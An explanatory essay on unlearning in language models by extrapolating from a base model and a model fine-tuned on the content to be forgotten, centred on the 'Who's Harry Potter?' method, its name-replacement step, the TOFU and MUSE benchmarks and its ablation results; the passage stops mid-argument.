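# Unlearning by combining a base model with a model fine-tuned on the content to be forgotten

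## What does it mean to unlearn by combining two models?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen part of its training data. For language models, the demand comes mainly from privacy and copyright concerns. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles. Developers could instead retrain the model without the disputed material, but this usually takes far too much compute. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) compares the more than 184,000 GPU-hours it took to pretrain Meta's Llama2-7b with about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning for its own unlearning method.

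That method belongs to a family in which developers first train a copy of the model to know the unwanted content better, then compare the copy with the original and adjust the original in the opposite direction. In a closely related method, used when the model learned the content only in a late stage of training, it may be enough to move the model part of the way back to its earlier state.

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities using p(t) = exp(v_t) / Σ exp(v_s), where v_t is the logit of token t and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to lower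 the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. Unlearning is judged against a retrained model, which has gone through the same training without the forget set and which some papers call the oracle. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines unlearning as the search for a model whose output probabilities are as close as possible to the retrained model's. By this definition, a model can forget too much. A model that never saw a novel will still guess some of its sentences correctly, because much of any novel is ordinary English. A model that does worse than that has over-forgotten, and its unusually poor guesses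 can reveal that the novel was once in the training data.

### The trouble with training in reverse

Gradient ascent, the simplest way to unlearn, trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The loss can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, because the negative logarithm of a probability grows indefinitely as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep raising the loss however much the model has already forgotten.

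Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, worked out how gradient ascent affects a simple classifier. The push on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model still gives that answer. Ascent therefore has little effect when p is near 1 and pushes hardest when p is near 0, after the answer has already been lost. From then on, each step keeps changing the model by a roughly constant amount to no purpose. In their experiments, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero. Its similarity to the retrained model improved briefly, then fell too, and its outputs turned into gibberish, a failure they named catastrophic collapse.

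Gradient ascent would do a second kind of damage even if the training stopped in time. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of Harry Potter introducing himself with the words "my name is". Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" there mostly teaches it to misunderstand "my name is". Most tokens in a novel can likewise be predicted from a command of English, without any knowledge of the plot. Where the plot does matter, ascent doesn't teach the model what to predict instead, so a model that learns to avoid "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend will switch to "Hermione". The goal is the generic prediction, which is the next token to be expected from a model that never saw the books.

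Researchers have since added terms that protect the retain set, or bounded the loss, as Zhang and colleagues do. These changes slow the collapse but do not determine where training should stop. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, ran six such methods for ten epochs (passes over the data) at five learning rates. Their leakage measure is near −100 before any forgetting, 0 for the retrained model, and above 0 when a model has forgotten too much. The bounded method of Zhang and colleagues scored between −100 and +52, depending only on the learning rate. Five of the six methods reached or passed the retrained model's level at some learning rate, but nothing in any of the methods made it settle there.

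*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) confirms that gradient ascent badly hurts performance on a control task, but finds that interpolating between the original model and the ascended one removes much of the damage. The interpolated models even had a better trade-off between forgetting and general accuracy than models made by extrapolating away from a normally fine-tuned model. This complicates the case against gradient ascent, because ascent can move a model in a useful direction but moves it too far.

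### The line through two models

Reinforcing the content needs only ordinary training, whose loss has a floor. Call the model before this training the base model and the model after it the reinforced model. Each is a long list of weights, θ_base and θ_reinforced, and the two lists define a straight line:

θ(λ) = θ_base + λ (θ_reinforced − θ_base)

The combined model is the base model at λ = 0 and the reinforced model at λ = 1. Values in between interpolate between the two, with λ = 0.5 giving the plain average. Negative values extrapolate beyond the base model, away from the reinforced one. For these values, we can write the blend strength as α = −λ, which gives (1 + α) θ_base − α θ_reinforced. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The difference between the two models' weights is called a task vector in this literature.

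The same line exists for the logits. Run both models on the same text, collect their scores v_base and v_reinforced for the next token, and combine them:

v(λ) = v_base + λ (v_reinforced − v_base)

As an invented example, suppose that after "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw" the base model gives "Ron" a logit of 6 and "the" a logit of 4, and that reinforcement raises "Ron" to 9 and leaves "the" at 4. "Ron" is then about 7 times as likely as "the" in the base model, and about 33 times as likely in the average of the two models (λ = 0.5). At α = 1, the logit of "Ron" falls to 3, and "the" becomes more likely. At α = 3, it falls to −3, and "the" becomes about 1,100 times as likely as "Ron". This may well make "Ron" less likely than it would seem to a reader who had never heard of the books.

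As the last figure suggests, the formula does not specify where on the line the retrained model lies, and it may not lie on the line at all. Choosing α therefore poses the same problem as deciding when to stop gradient ascent. But α is easier to adjust in practice, because it is a single number that one can vary after training, with little computation, while checking the effect on the model's other abilities.

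The two versions of the line would coincide if a model's logits changed in exact proportion to its weights. Huang and colleagues argue that this holds approximately for small changes to a well-trained model. It may not hold for larger changes. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that, along the straight line from an original model's weights to those of an unlearned one, the model behaved much like the original for much of the way and forgot strongly only near certain points. It also lost word-for-word recall before it lost knowledge of the facts. That line ends at a model that an unlearning method had already produced, so the finding does not transfer directly to extrapolation, but it is a reason to doubt that doubling α will double the forgetting.

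### What "blending" hides

People describe all of this as blending two models, and the word covers two situations that call for opposite moves.

When the base model has already learned the content, as Llama2 had learned Harry Potter, averaging it with a copy that has learned the content even better cannot be expected to help. For logits, this follows from the formula, because the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with λ. If reinforcement raises the odds of "Ron" against "the", every positive λ raises them too. For weights, this is not a theorem, but it is reasonable to expect the average to retain at least as much of the content as the base model. Forgetting therefore requires extrapolation.

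In the other situation, only the fine-tuned copy saw the content. The base model, at λ = 0, is then free of it, and any step from the copy towards the base model may weaken the content. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) gives a general reason for this, which is that averaging weights tends to preserve what both models have learned and lose what only one of them has. In *Cheap Forgetting*, Pandey reports a case in which secret digit strings planted in the fine-tuning data could no longer be extracted halfway between the two models. But λ = 0 also undoes everything else that the fine-tuning taught, so interpolation is useful only if the unwanted content fades sooner than the rest.

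The approach has no agreed name, so searching for it takes several terms. Eldan and Russinovich call their step "reinforcement bootstrapping". Huang and colleagues use "model extrapolation" and "memorize to forget", and their "memorization model" corresponds to Eldan and Russinovich's reinforced model. Combining weights is called "task arithmetic". *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) calls it "model state arithmetic" when it starts from an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). *Unmerge* (2026) uses "unmerging" for a related technique that does not use a separately trained copy. Combining outputs is usually called "logit difference", as in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), and averaging is called "model fusion" or "linear adapter interpolation".

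The labels given to these methods can be misleading. Ren and colleagues classify task arithmetic as a method intended to remove knowledge and logit difference as one intended only to suppress it, although both subtract one model from another. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe the Harry Potter method as an interpolation, but their formula has a minus sign and goes past the original model. They also write it with probabilities instead of logits, which is not equivalent. For example, if reinforcement raises a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.9, their formula with α = 1 gives the token a probability of −0.1.

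### The two benchmarks

Most of the later evidence comes from two test suites. The older one, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), contains 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote 20 pairs for each author from preset attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions. Because the authors are invented, no model can have learned about them in pretraining. A model is first fine-tuned on all 200, and the task is to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of them. A second model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, serves as the retrained model.

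Forget quality, the main score, is computed from a truth ratio. For each question about a forgotten author, this ratio is the average probability the model gives to five wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right answer, with both adjusted for length. The ratio uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. A model that has learned about the author has a low ratio. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the retrained model. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, and a value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models. A Llama-2-7B that had learned all the authors scored about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10% set. Four baseline methods built on gradient ascent or trained refusals never exceeded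 0.05 on the 1% set, even after ten epochs.

A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference, which does not prove that there is none. The 1% set has only 40 questions and the 10% set has 400, so the same gap between two models will tend to give a higher p-value on the smaller set. TOFU pairs forget quality with model utility, the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and world facts, so a single score near zero sharply lowers the mean. The benchmark remains in use, for instance in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026).

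MUSE uses real text. Its News corpus consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, and its Books corpus has the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. Lee and colleagues chose starting models that had seen neither. Four of the suite's six criteria matter most here:

- Verbatim memory: give the model the opening of a passage and measure the overlap between its continuation and the true one.
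- Factual memory: measure the same overlap for answers to questions about the forget set.
- Retained utility: do this for questions about the retain set.
- Privacy leakage: test whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was once in the training data.

The leakage test compares the model's familiarity with the forget set to its familiarity with comparable unseen text. The resulting AUC is near 0 when the forget set is far more familiar, near 0.5 when the two are about equally familiar, and near 1 when the forget set is far less familiar. The score is (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained, so negative values mean too little forgetting and positive values too much. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that the familiarity measure can vary a good deal with the choice of text samples.

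No single score is enough to judge an unlearning method. On News, the retrained model still scores 20.8 for verbatim memory and 33.1 for factual memory, so a zero on either is a sign of damage. Gradient ascent scored zero on both, and its leakage of 5.2% was the closest to ideal of the eight methods tested, but its retained utility was also zero, which means the model was broken.

Both suites introduce the content through fine-tuning, so either of the situations above can occur, depending on which model is used as the base. Interpolation moves back towards the pretrained model, which was never trained on the content. Extrapolation starts from the fine-tuned model, which has already learned the content, and trains a copy of it further on the same content. Because the content enters only in fine-tuning, producing a retrained model without it also takes little compute. Eldan and Russinovich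 had no such model to compare against for Harry Potter, because Llama2 had learned the books in pretraining.

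## How are two models' predictions turned into a target for forgetting?

Eldan and Russinovich had no retrained model, so in 2023 they devised a method to estimate what one would predict. Unlearning by comparing two models' predictions began with this method.

The developers use the combined logits to work out which token an uninformed reader might expect next at each position in the Harry Potter text. Then they fine-tune the base model on the original text, with those tokens as the correct answers. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", for example, the target should be some ordinary continuation instead of "Ron". This stage is standard fine-tuning, without the runaway loss of gradient ascent. Afterwards the developers can discard the reinforced model, because the fine-tuned base model works without it.

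*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) describes the procedure as a heuristic for generating fine-tuning examples. The difficult part is choosing the target predictions. Eldan and Russinovich base them on both the difference between the base and reinforced models' predictions and the base model's predictions when it reads the story with the names changed.

### The difference between two sets of logits

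The reinforced model recalls the books more accurately than the base model does, but its usefulness comes mostly from another habit, which is that it drifts into Harry Potter with very little prompting. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead", though neither prompt mentions the books. A token whose logit grew during reinforcement is therefore likely to have something to do with them. Eldan and Russinovich start from the base model's logits and subtract a multiple of that growth:

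v_generic = v_base − α (v_reinforced − v_base)

This is extrapolation in logits, with α as the blend strength. Because the softmax exponentiates logits, subtracting them amounts to dividing probabilities, and the same formula can be written as

p_generic(t) ∝ p_base(t)^(1+α) / p_reinforced(t)^α

where ∝ leaves out the final division that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The right-hand side equals p_base × (p_base / p_reinforced)^α, which is perhaps easier to read: take the base model's probability and scale it down if reinforcement increased it, or up if reinforcement reduced it.

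Combining logits this way predates its use for unlearning. *DExperts* (2021), a method for steering generated text away from toxicity and other unwanted attributes, adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to a model's logits, where z⁺ comes from an "expert" on desirable text and z⁻ from an "anti-expert" on undesirable text. The unlearning formula is the special case in which the base model is also the expert and the reinforced model is the anti-expert.

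As it stands, the formula also rewards every token whose logit fell during reinforcement, and there may be no good reason for that. Suppose that the base model gives "accordion" a logit of −3 in some sentence where the word would be absurd, and that reinforcement happens to lower it to −5. At α = 5, the formula raises it to 7, which could easily make it the top prediction. Eldan and Russinovich therefore use a modified version, their equation (1):

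v_generic = v_base − α ReLU(v_reinforced − v_base)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so "accordion" now stays at −3. The stated reason for using it is that only the logits that increased carry the wanted information. This version also "seems to yield better results", according to the paper, which gives no figures for the comparison.

### A worked example

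This example uses the prompt "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw" and, for simplicity, assumes only four possible next tokens. The logits below are invented, and the last three columns come from applying the ReLU formula.

| Next token | Base | Reinforced | Change | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 5 | 7 | +2 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Hermione | 4.5 | 6.2 | +1.7 | 2.8 | 1.1 | −4 |
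| Sarah | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| the | 1 | 1.1 | +0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

At α = 1, the correction is too weak and "Ron" is still the top prediction. At α = 2, "Sarah" ranks above both of the book's names. The change happens at α = 1.5.

Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5, which in this example lowers the logit for "Ron" to −5. That is far too low for sampling text directly from these logits, but the label is just the token with the highest logit, so it is "Sarah" at both α = 2 and α = 5. As α grows further, the label settles on the token with the highest base logit among those that reinforcement did not raise.

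A large α can still do harm when reinforcement happens to raise the score of a token unrelated to the content to be forgotten. If reinforcement had raised the score of "Sarah" by 0.4, α = 5 would have lowered that score to 0 in the combined prediction, and the label would have become "the".

With the ReLU, the target can also change when neither model's predictions do. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of a model's logits doesn't change its predictions. Such a shift doesn't affect the result of the plain formula either, but it can change the result of the ReLU version. If every reinforced logit in the table were 2 lower, the reinforced model would make the same predictions, but none of its logits would exceed the base model's. The correction would then be zero, and the label would be "Ron" at any α.

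Eldan and Russinovich introduce the method as a search for tokens whose *probabilities* did not increase, but they compute with logits. In the example, Hermione's probability falls from 0.36 to 0.31 even though her logit rises by 1.7, because Ron's rises by more. If the ReLU formula used log-probabilities, it would penalise only "Ron", and above α ≈ 3.6 the label would switch to "Hermione", the same outcome that made gradient ascent unattractive. Logits do better here only because the two models' logits are at about the same overall level. That is probably a safe assumption after light fine-tuning, since the training loss pushes some logits up and others down by amounts that sum to zero.

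### Where the difference misleads

Eldan and Russinovich describe two situations in which the comparison gives the wrong label.

In one case, the reinforced model predicts the plot better and so favors a different character as the next one mentioned. The paper's example has Harry leaving Dumbledore's office, eager to tell his friends about a discovery, and ends "On his way to find". Suppose the base model gives "Ron" a logit of 6 and "Hermione" 5.5, while the reinforced model gives them 5.8 and 7.5, and the other two tokens keep their logits from the table. At α = 1, "Hermione" drops to 3.5 and "Ron" stays at 6, so the probability of "Ron" rises from 0.61 to 0.90. At α = 5 it reaches 0.98. Increasing α only makes the problem worse, because the whole correction falls on "Hermione".

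The method can still work when reinforcement changes the order of the names. If it had raised both, "Ron" from 6 to 6.5 and "Hermione" from 5.5 to 7, "Sarah" would rank first, but only with an α above 8.

The other situation is a more serious problem for the idea. When a prompt names a main character, the base model may already be almost certain of the answer, so reinforcement barely changes it. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama2 gives nearly all of its probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Suppose their base logits are 12 and 11, the logit for "Sarah" is 2, and reinforcement raises the first two by 0.1 each. At α = 5, the formula lowers "Ron" by 0.5 to 11.5, still 9.5 above "Sarah". Changing the label would require an α above 100, and at that strength a chance rise of 0.05 in any other token's logit would lower that token by 5 points.

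The cause is the factor 1 − p, where p is the correct token's probability. This factor scales the updates in ordinary training just as it does in gradient ascent. Where the base model's predictions are already confident, further training on the books barely changes them, so the two models differ least where the base model has learned the books best. The same problem arises when two names share nearly all the probability, because training on the text mostly moves probability from one to the other and does little to raise both relative to "Sarah".

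The comparison works best on vague prompts like "His best friends were", where fine-tuning can still make the base model more confident. It helps little on prompts that name Harry Potter outright, and Eldan and Russinovich's tests of reinforcement alone support this.

### Replacing the names

The remedy is to replace the names in the prompt with unremarkable ones and see what the base model predicts then. Llama2 completes "Harry Potter studies" with "magic" or "wizardry", whereas a model trained on no text about him might predict "art" or "the sciences". With the name replaced, the base model can produce that kind of completion itself.

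Eldan and Russinovich considered a cruder method, swapping the model's internal representation of the word "Harry" for that of "Jon". They rejected it because a user could undo it by making the same swap in the prompt and reversing it in the reply. The model has to lose the *link* between Harry Potter and magic or Hogwarts, so during the final fine-tuning its input is the original text, with the original names, and only the labels come from the altered version.

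To find the names, Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the books and asked it to list the expressions unique to them, each with a substitute that would fit the text but isn't specific to the series. "Harry" became "Jon", "Ron" became "Tom", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Felix Felicis" became "Fortune Elixir". The combined lists formed a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. Eldan and Russinovich call the original expressions anchor terms and the substitutes generic translations. The procedure then goes through the books block by block, replaces the anchor terms, runs the base model on the result and uses its predictions as labels for the corresponding positions in the original.

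Many of the substitutes keep the genre. "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy" and "house-elves" becomes "magic servants", so the text given to the base model is still about a school of magic. That seems right, because a model that had never been trained on the books could also infer from the page that the text was a fantasy novel. But a model that has learned the series well may still recognise it from a boy with a scar and two loyal friends, whatever they are called.

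Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, offer an account of why changing names should work at all. Their example is a German historian, Wilhelm Wattenbach, and the sentence "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", which continues "Rantzau". The facts of his life influence both the text so far and the next word, which makes them, in the language of causal inference, a confounder. To remove their influence, one would average the prediction over all the lives he might have had:

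p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_e p(Y | X = x, E = e) p(E = e)

Here x is the text, Y the next token, and e one possible set of facts about him. The "do" means that the text is fixed from outside, so it is no longer evidence about which facts are true. A trained model has learned only the real facts. But if another person's name replaces his in the text, the model predicts from that person's facts, which can stand in for one alternative set of facts about him. On this reading, Eldan and Russinovich's name replacement computes a single term of the sum.

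Liu and colleagues average over 20 names instead. The averaged predictions are flatter, and a model trained on them tends to reply that it doesn't know. It did so for over 90% of the questions about people it was supposed to forget. On TOFU, however, a version with one name came closer to the model retrained without the data to be forgotten, whose predictions are more sharply peaked. Averaging over many names may therefore improve the model's replies while making it less like the retrained model.

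Their account also assumes that all the model's information about other people and places stays fixed while the facts about one person vary. Eldan and Russinovich replace a whole fictional world at once, so the justification applies to their method only if one treats that world as a single target.

The dictionary also depends on the subject more than any other part of the method does. The Harry Potter books are full of invented names, and GPT-4 had already learned about them in training. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that both facts helped. They report preliminary experiments in which GPT-4 could still extract useful terms from unfamiliar text, and suggest that counting unusual word sequences might also work. They leave open whether the approach would work for textbooks and other non-fiction, whose content lies more in ideas than in names.

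### Keeping the story consistent

Changing the names causes a new problem. Eldan and Russinovich give the example "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'". The base model receives this sentence with "Jon" in both places, so it predicts "Jon" after "my name is". That prediction becomes the label for the original sentence, and fine-tuning teaches the model that a character called Harry introduces himself as Jon. They found that models trained this way did produce such inconsistencies.

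They changed the loss to skip every appearance of an anchor term after the first in a block, so the second "Harry" above has no label. They also lowered the logits of substitutes whose originals had already appeared in the block, which makes "Jon" less likely to be a label elsewhere.

These are patches, and Liu and colleagues argue for a more principled repair. Forgetting who Harry is should change the model's predictions about him without changing the subject of the sentence. So after running the model on the altered text, they move the probability of the substitute name onto the original name wherever the original text mentions the person. The label after "my name is" would then be "Harry", which is correct because the name can be read from the sentence. They also tested what happens without this step, using well-known people as substitutes to make the effect visible. When "Donald Trump"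 replaced the name of the actress Dany Robin, the model answered a question about Robin's birth name with Trump's.

Leaving names out of the loss has another drawback. A model with no information about an author should be poor at predicting the author's surname from the first name, but a method that never trains on the tokens inside a name can't produce this effect. For their TOFU experiments, Liu and colleagues therefore altered the beginning of each name or title before prompting the model for the rest.

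A substitute may have more or fewer tokens than the term it replaces, so the procedure has to map each position in the original text to its counterpart in the altered text. Llama2 also tokenizes "Harry" in two ways, depending on whether a space comes before it. Eldan and Russinovich refer readers to their code repository for these details, but Liu and colleagues found no code available and had to rebuild the method from the description.

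### What the algorithm actually computes

Eldan and Russinovich say that they combine the two sources of evidence according to equation (1). Their pseudocode, Algorithm 1, does something slightly different. Write x for a block of the original text and x′ for the same block after the substitutions. Equation (1), as they introduce it, runs both models on x. Algorithm 1 runs the reinforced model on x and the base model on x′:

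v_generic = v_base(x′) − α ReLU(v_reinforced(x) − v_base(x′))

Their ablation suggests that the pseudocode is the correct version. They describe the test of name replacement alone as setting α = 0 in equation (1). If both models were given x, that setting would leave the base model's ordinary predictions unchanged, and nothing would be unlearned. The description makes sense only if the base model is given x′.

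The quantity inside the ReLU now mixes two effects, as one can see by adding and subtracting v_base(x):

v_reinforced(x) − v_base(x′) = [v_reinforced(x) − v_base(x)] + [v_base(x) − v_base(x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of reinforcement, as before. The second is the effect of the names, or how much more likely a token becomes when the base model's input contains "Harry" instead of "Jon". The second bracket largely solves the problem of the confident base model. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the first bracket is close to zero for "Ron", but the second should be large.

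In many such cases the altered text will already have produced a harmless label, and the subtraction won't change it. The subtraction matters when the base model still gives the original name the highest logit despite the new names in the text. Suppose it gives "Ron" a logit of 5 and "Sarah" 4. On the original text, the reinforced model gives them 9 and 1.5. The offset for "Ron" is 4, so at α = 5 its logit falls to −15, while "Sarah" stays at 4 and the label is harmless.

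The same arithmetic makes the consistency problem worse. Suppose that after "Hi, my name is", the base model reading the altered text gives "Jon" a score of 10 and "Harry" a score of 2, while the reinforced model reading the original text gives "Jon" 2 and "Harry" 10. At α = 5, the score for "Harry" drops to −38. The algorithm treats a word that anyone could copy from earlier in the sentence as if it were knowledge of the books, which is a good reason to drop that position from the loss. The ReLU also matters more here than in the original formula. Without it, the score for "Jon" would rise from 10 to 50, and the algorithm would promote the substitute names.

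Half of this calculation uses a response to a different text, so the labels do not come from a point on the line between the base model and the reinforced model, which contains only combinations of their responses to the same text. Even this first and best-known example of the approach is therefore only partly an extrapolation between two models, and its results alone can't show how well extrapolation works.

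### From labels to an unlearned model

The training text contained 3.1 million tokens. About 2.1 million came from the books, and the rest from synthetic discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries about them. To make the reinforced model, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the chat version of Llama2-7b on this text for three epochs, in blocks of 512 tokens, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. They then computed the labels with α = 5 and fine-tuned the original chat model on them for two epochs, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Both runs used batches of 8 blocks and accumulated gradients over 16 batches before each update.

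They put the final stage at roughly 150 gradient steps, but their other settings imply about 95 if every block is full. Each update covers 8 × 16 × 512, or about 65,500 tokens, and the stage makes two passes over 3.1 million tokens. The final stage is short either way, and training the reinforced model beforehand takes about as much work, at about 140 steps by the same arithmetic.

The pseudocode stores the entire vector of adjusted logits as the target, but the paper's summary of the procedure keeps only the top token, and the paper's sample of training data has one label per position. In that sample, where Hermione is clutching at Ron, the label in place of "Ron" is "her". Most other labels are what the base model would have predicted, so the training also reinforces the model's ordinary English while it removes the content of the books.

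With a single token as the label, the fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 1. A model that had never seen the books would spread its probability over many ordinary names. Training on reasonable labels can therefore still make the model too confident. The small learning rate and the early stop presumably limit this.

The model may also forget more than intended. In their blog post on the method, Eldan and Russinovich warn that it may lose general knowledge about the series, such as that found on Wikipedia, along with the contents of the novels. This is unsurprising, since a third of the training text imitates such material. They propose restoring this knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model on the material it should have kept.

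Later papers that use "Who's Harry Potter" as a baseline don't always test this procedure. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues apply the probability formula each time they sample a token, with no substitute names and no final fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' re-implementation keeps the name changes but leaves out the reinforced model. Each baseline tests only half of the method, so a poor score for either is weak evidence about how well the two halves work together.

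## How much did the reinforced model contribute to forgetting Harry Potter?

Eldan and Russinovich ran the full procedure on the chat version of Llama2-7b. They also ran one version without name replacement and another without the reinforced model. Comparing the three is the most direct way to find out how much the reinforced model contributed, though the answer depends on how well they could measure forgetting.

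### Two familiarity scores

They had no retrained model to compare against, so they devised two scores for how familiar a model seems with the books.

For the completion score, GPT-4 was given random 300-word passages from the books and wrote 300 prompts that a reader of the series would complete in a way that shows familiarity with it. Some prompts name the main characters, while others only hint at the books, for instance with a three-headed dog. The model under test completes every prompt, and GPT-4 looks for references to the books that were not already in the prompt. A completion with a name or detail unique to the books counts five points. One that brings in typical themes such as wizards, without any hint of them in the prompt, counts one point, and lucky guesses count nothing.

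Eldan and Russinovich don't state what they divide the total by. Their figures are consistent with dividing by either 300, the number of prompts, or 1,500, the highest possible total. Either way, the original Llama2 scored less than 30% of the maximum, although it knew the books well. Many of the prompts must have elicited little of that knowledge, so a low score after unlearning is weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems.

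GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge. Eldan and Russinovich mention its "apparent inaccuracy" and inspected the completions from the final training run by hand, but they don't report how often it was wrong or whether the published scores include their corrections. They used GPT-4 to judge completions while searching for good training settings. The tests of each half of the method also involved such searches, so those results may be less reliable than the final run's.

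The probability score doesn't require a judge. From the 300 prompts, they picked 30 that they could adapt so that the next token would show whether the model remembered the books. They sorted the plausible next tokens by hand into those specific to the books and generic ones. For example, after "Harry Potter studies", "magic" is specific and "law" is generic. The score is the total probability on the specific tokens, averaged over the 30 prompts.

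The sorting isn't always this easy. For the prompt "In the Defense against the Dark Arts class ...", the base model gave nearly all its probability to "forehead". The unlearned model still gave it 19%, behind "hand" at 62%. The familiarity score probably doesn't count this remnant. After 60 training steps, "magic" and "forehead" had a combined probability of 0.54 in their two prompts, but the reported score of 0.012 allows a total of only about 0.36 across all 30 prompts. Leaving "forehead" out is defensible, because a forehead is a common place for a scar. But only a retrained model could show how likely the word ought to be. For the same reason, nobody knows what familiarity score the unlearned model should have reached, and it may well be above zero.

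Eldan and Russinovich also tested the method on Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model trained on synthetic text, after adding the books to its training data. This second experiment might have helped here, because the unmodified Phi-1.5 would have been a rough stand-in for a model retrained without the books. However, they report only that the results were "qualitatively very similar" to those for Llama2.

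### The course of the forgetting

The table shows the familiarity scores alongside scores on seven standard question sets covering school science, reading and common sense. The last column gives the scores for the version with name replacement only, which Eldan and Russinovich rounded to two decimals. The means in the bottom row are calculated from the other figures.

| | Base model | Full method, 20 steps | Full method, 120 steps | Name replacement alone |
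|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | same as full method |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 | not reported |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
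| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 | 0.61 |
| Mean of the seven | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.605 | 0.589 |

By these measures the full method worked very well. A completion score of 0.007 means that between 2 and 11 of the 300 completions still showed some familiarity, depending on the divisor. The model now continued "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon".

Most of the forgetting happened in the first 20 steps, which account for nearly 90% of the fall in the completion score. The mean benchmark score hardly changed over those steps. Almost all the damage to general ability came in the remaining 100 steps. The completion score fell from 0.040 to 0.007 by step 80 and then stayed there, while the benchmark scores kept declining.

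This also affects the paper's main comparison, which uses the unlearned model's benchmark scores from step 80. Microsoft's description of the released model repeats these scores but gives the length of training as 120 steps. The scores at the two steps differ only slightly, by at most 0.008 on any benchmark.

None of the seven benchmarks covers topics close to the books, such as other fantasy novels or British boarding schools, so they can show that the model still works but not whether the unlearning damaged related knowledge. The familiarity scores are also limited, because they count a fabricated answer as a success. When asked who Harry Potter is, the unlearned model described "a British actor, writer, and director". In their blog post, Eldan and Russinovich attribute such fabrications to Llama2's general tendency to make up an answer when it lacks the information.

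### Each half on its own

With the reinforced model and no name replacement, the completion score "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3", whatever settings Eldan and Russinovich tried. This could mean either that the score fell by at most 30%, from 0.290 to about 0.203, or that it never fell below 0.087, which is 0.3 times its original value. The full method reached 0.007, so these two limits are about 29 and 12 times as high, respectively. Even 0.087 is more than double the score the full method reached in its first 20 steps.

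This version was also "completely ineffective" on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are", as one would expect where the base model is already nearly certain of the answer. It did somewhat better with less obvious prompts. After "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was", the model became much less likely to continue with "Harry Potter", though Eldan and Russinovich give no figures for this example.

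Name replacement alone was far more effective than the reinforced model alone. Eldan and Russinovich searched for settings that lowered the completion score to that of the full method while best preserving the benchmark scores. They found settings that reached this target, so the reinforced model was not necessary for this level of forgetting. But the mean benchmark score fell by 0.031, about twice the full method's loss of 0.014.

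WinoGrande accounts for about 40% of the gap between the two versions. It tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and guessing would score 0.5. Name replacement alone so removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, while the full method removed 4%. One possible reason is that training on substituted names makes the model worse at tracking who is who, and that the version without the reinforced model needed more of this training. Eldan and Russinovich did not test this explanation or give margins of error for the scores.

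So the reinforced model seems to have improved the trade-off while producing little forgetting by itself. I would call that improvement modest at most, for two reasons.

The comparison covers only one point, near the lowest completion score reached, where further forgetting had the greatest downside in the full method's results. At a score of 0.040, the two versions might have differed much less, or not at all.

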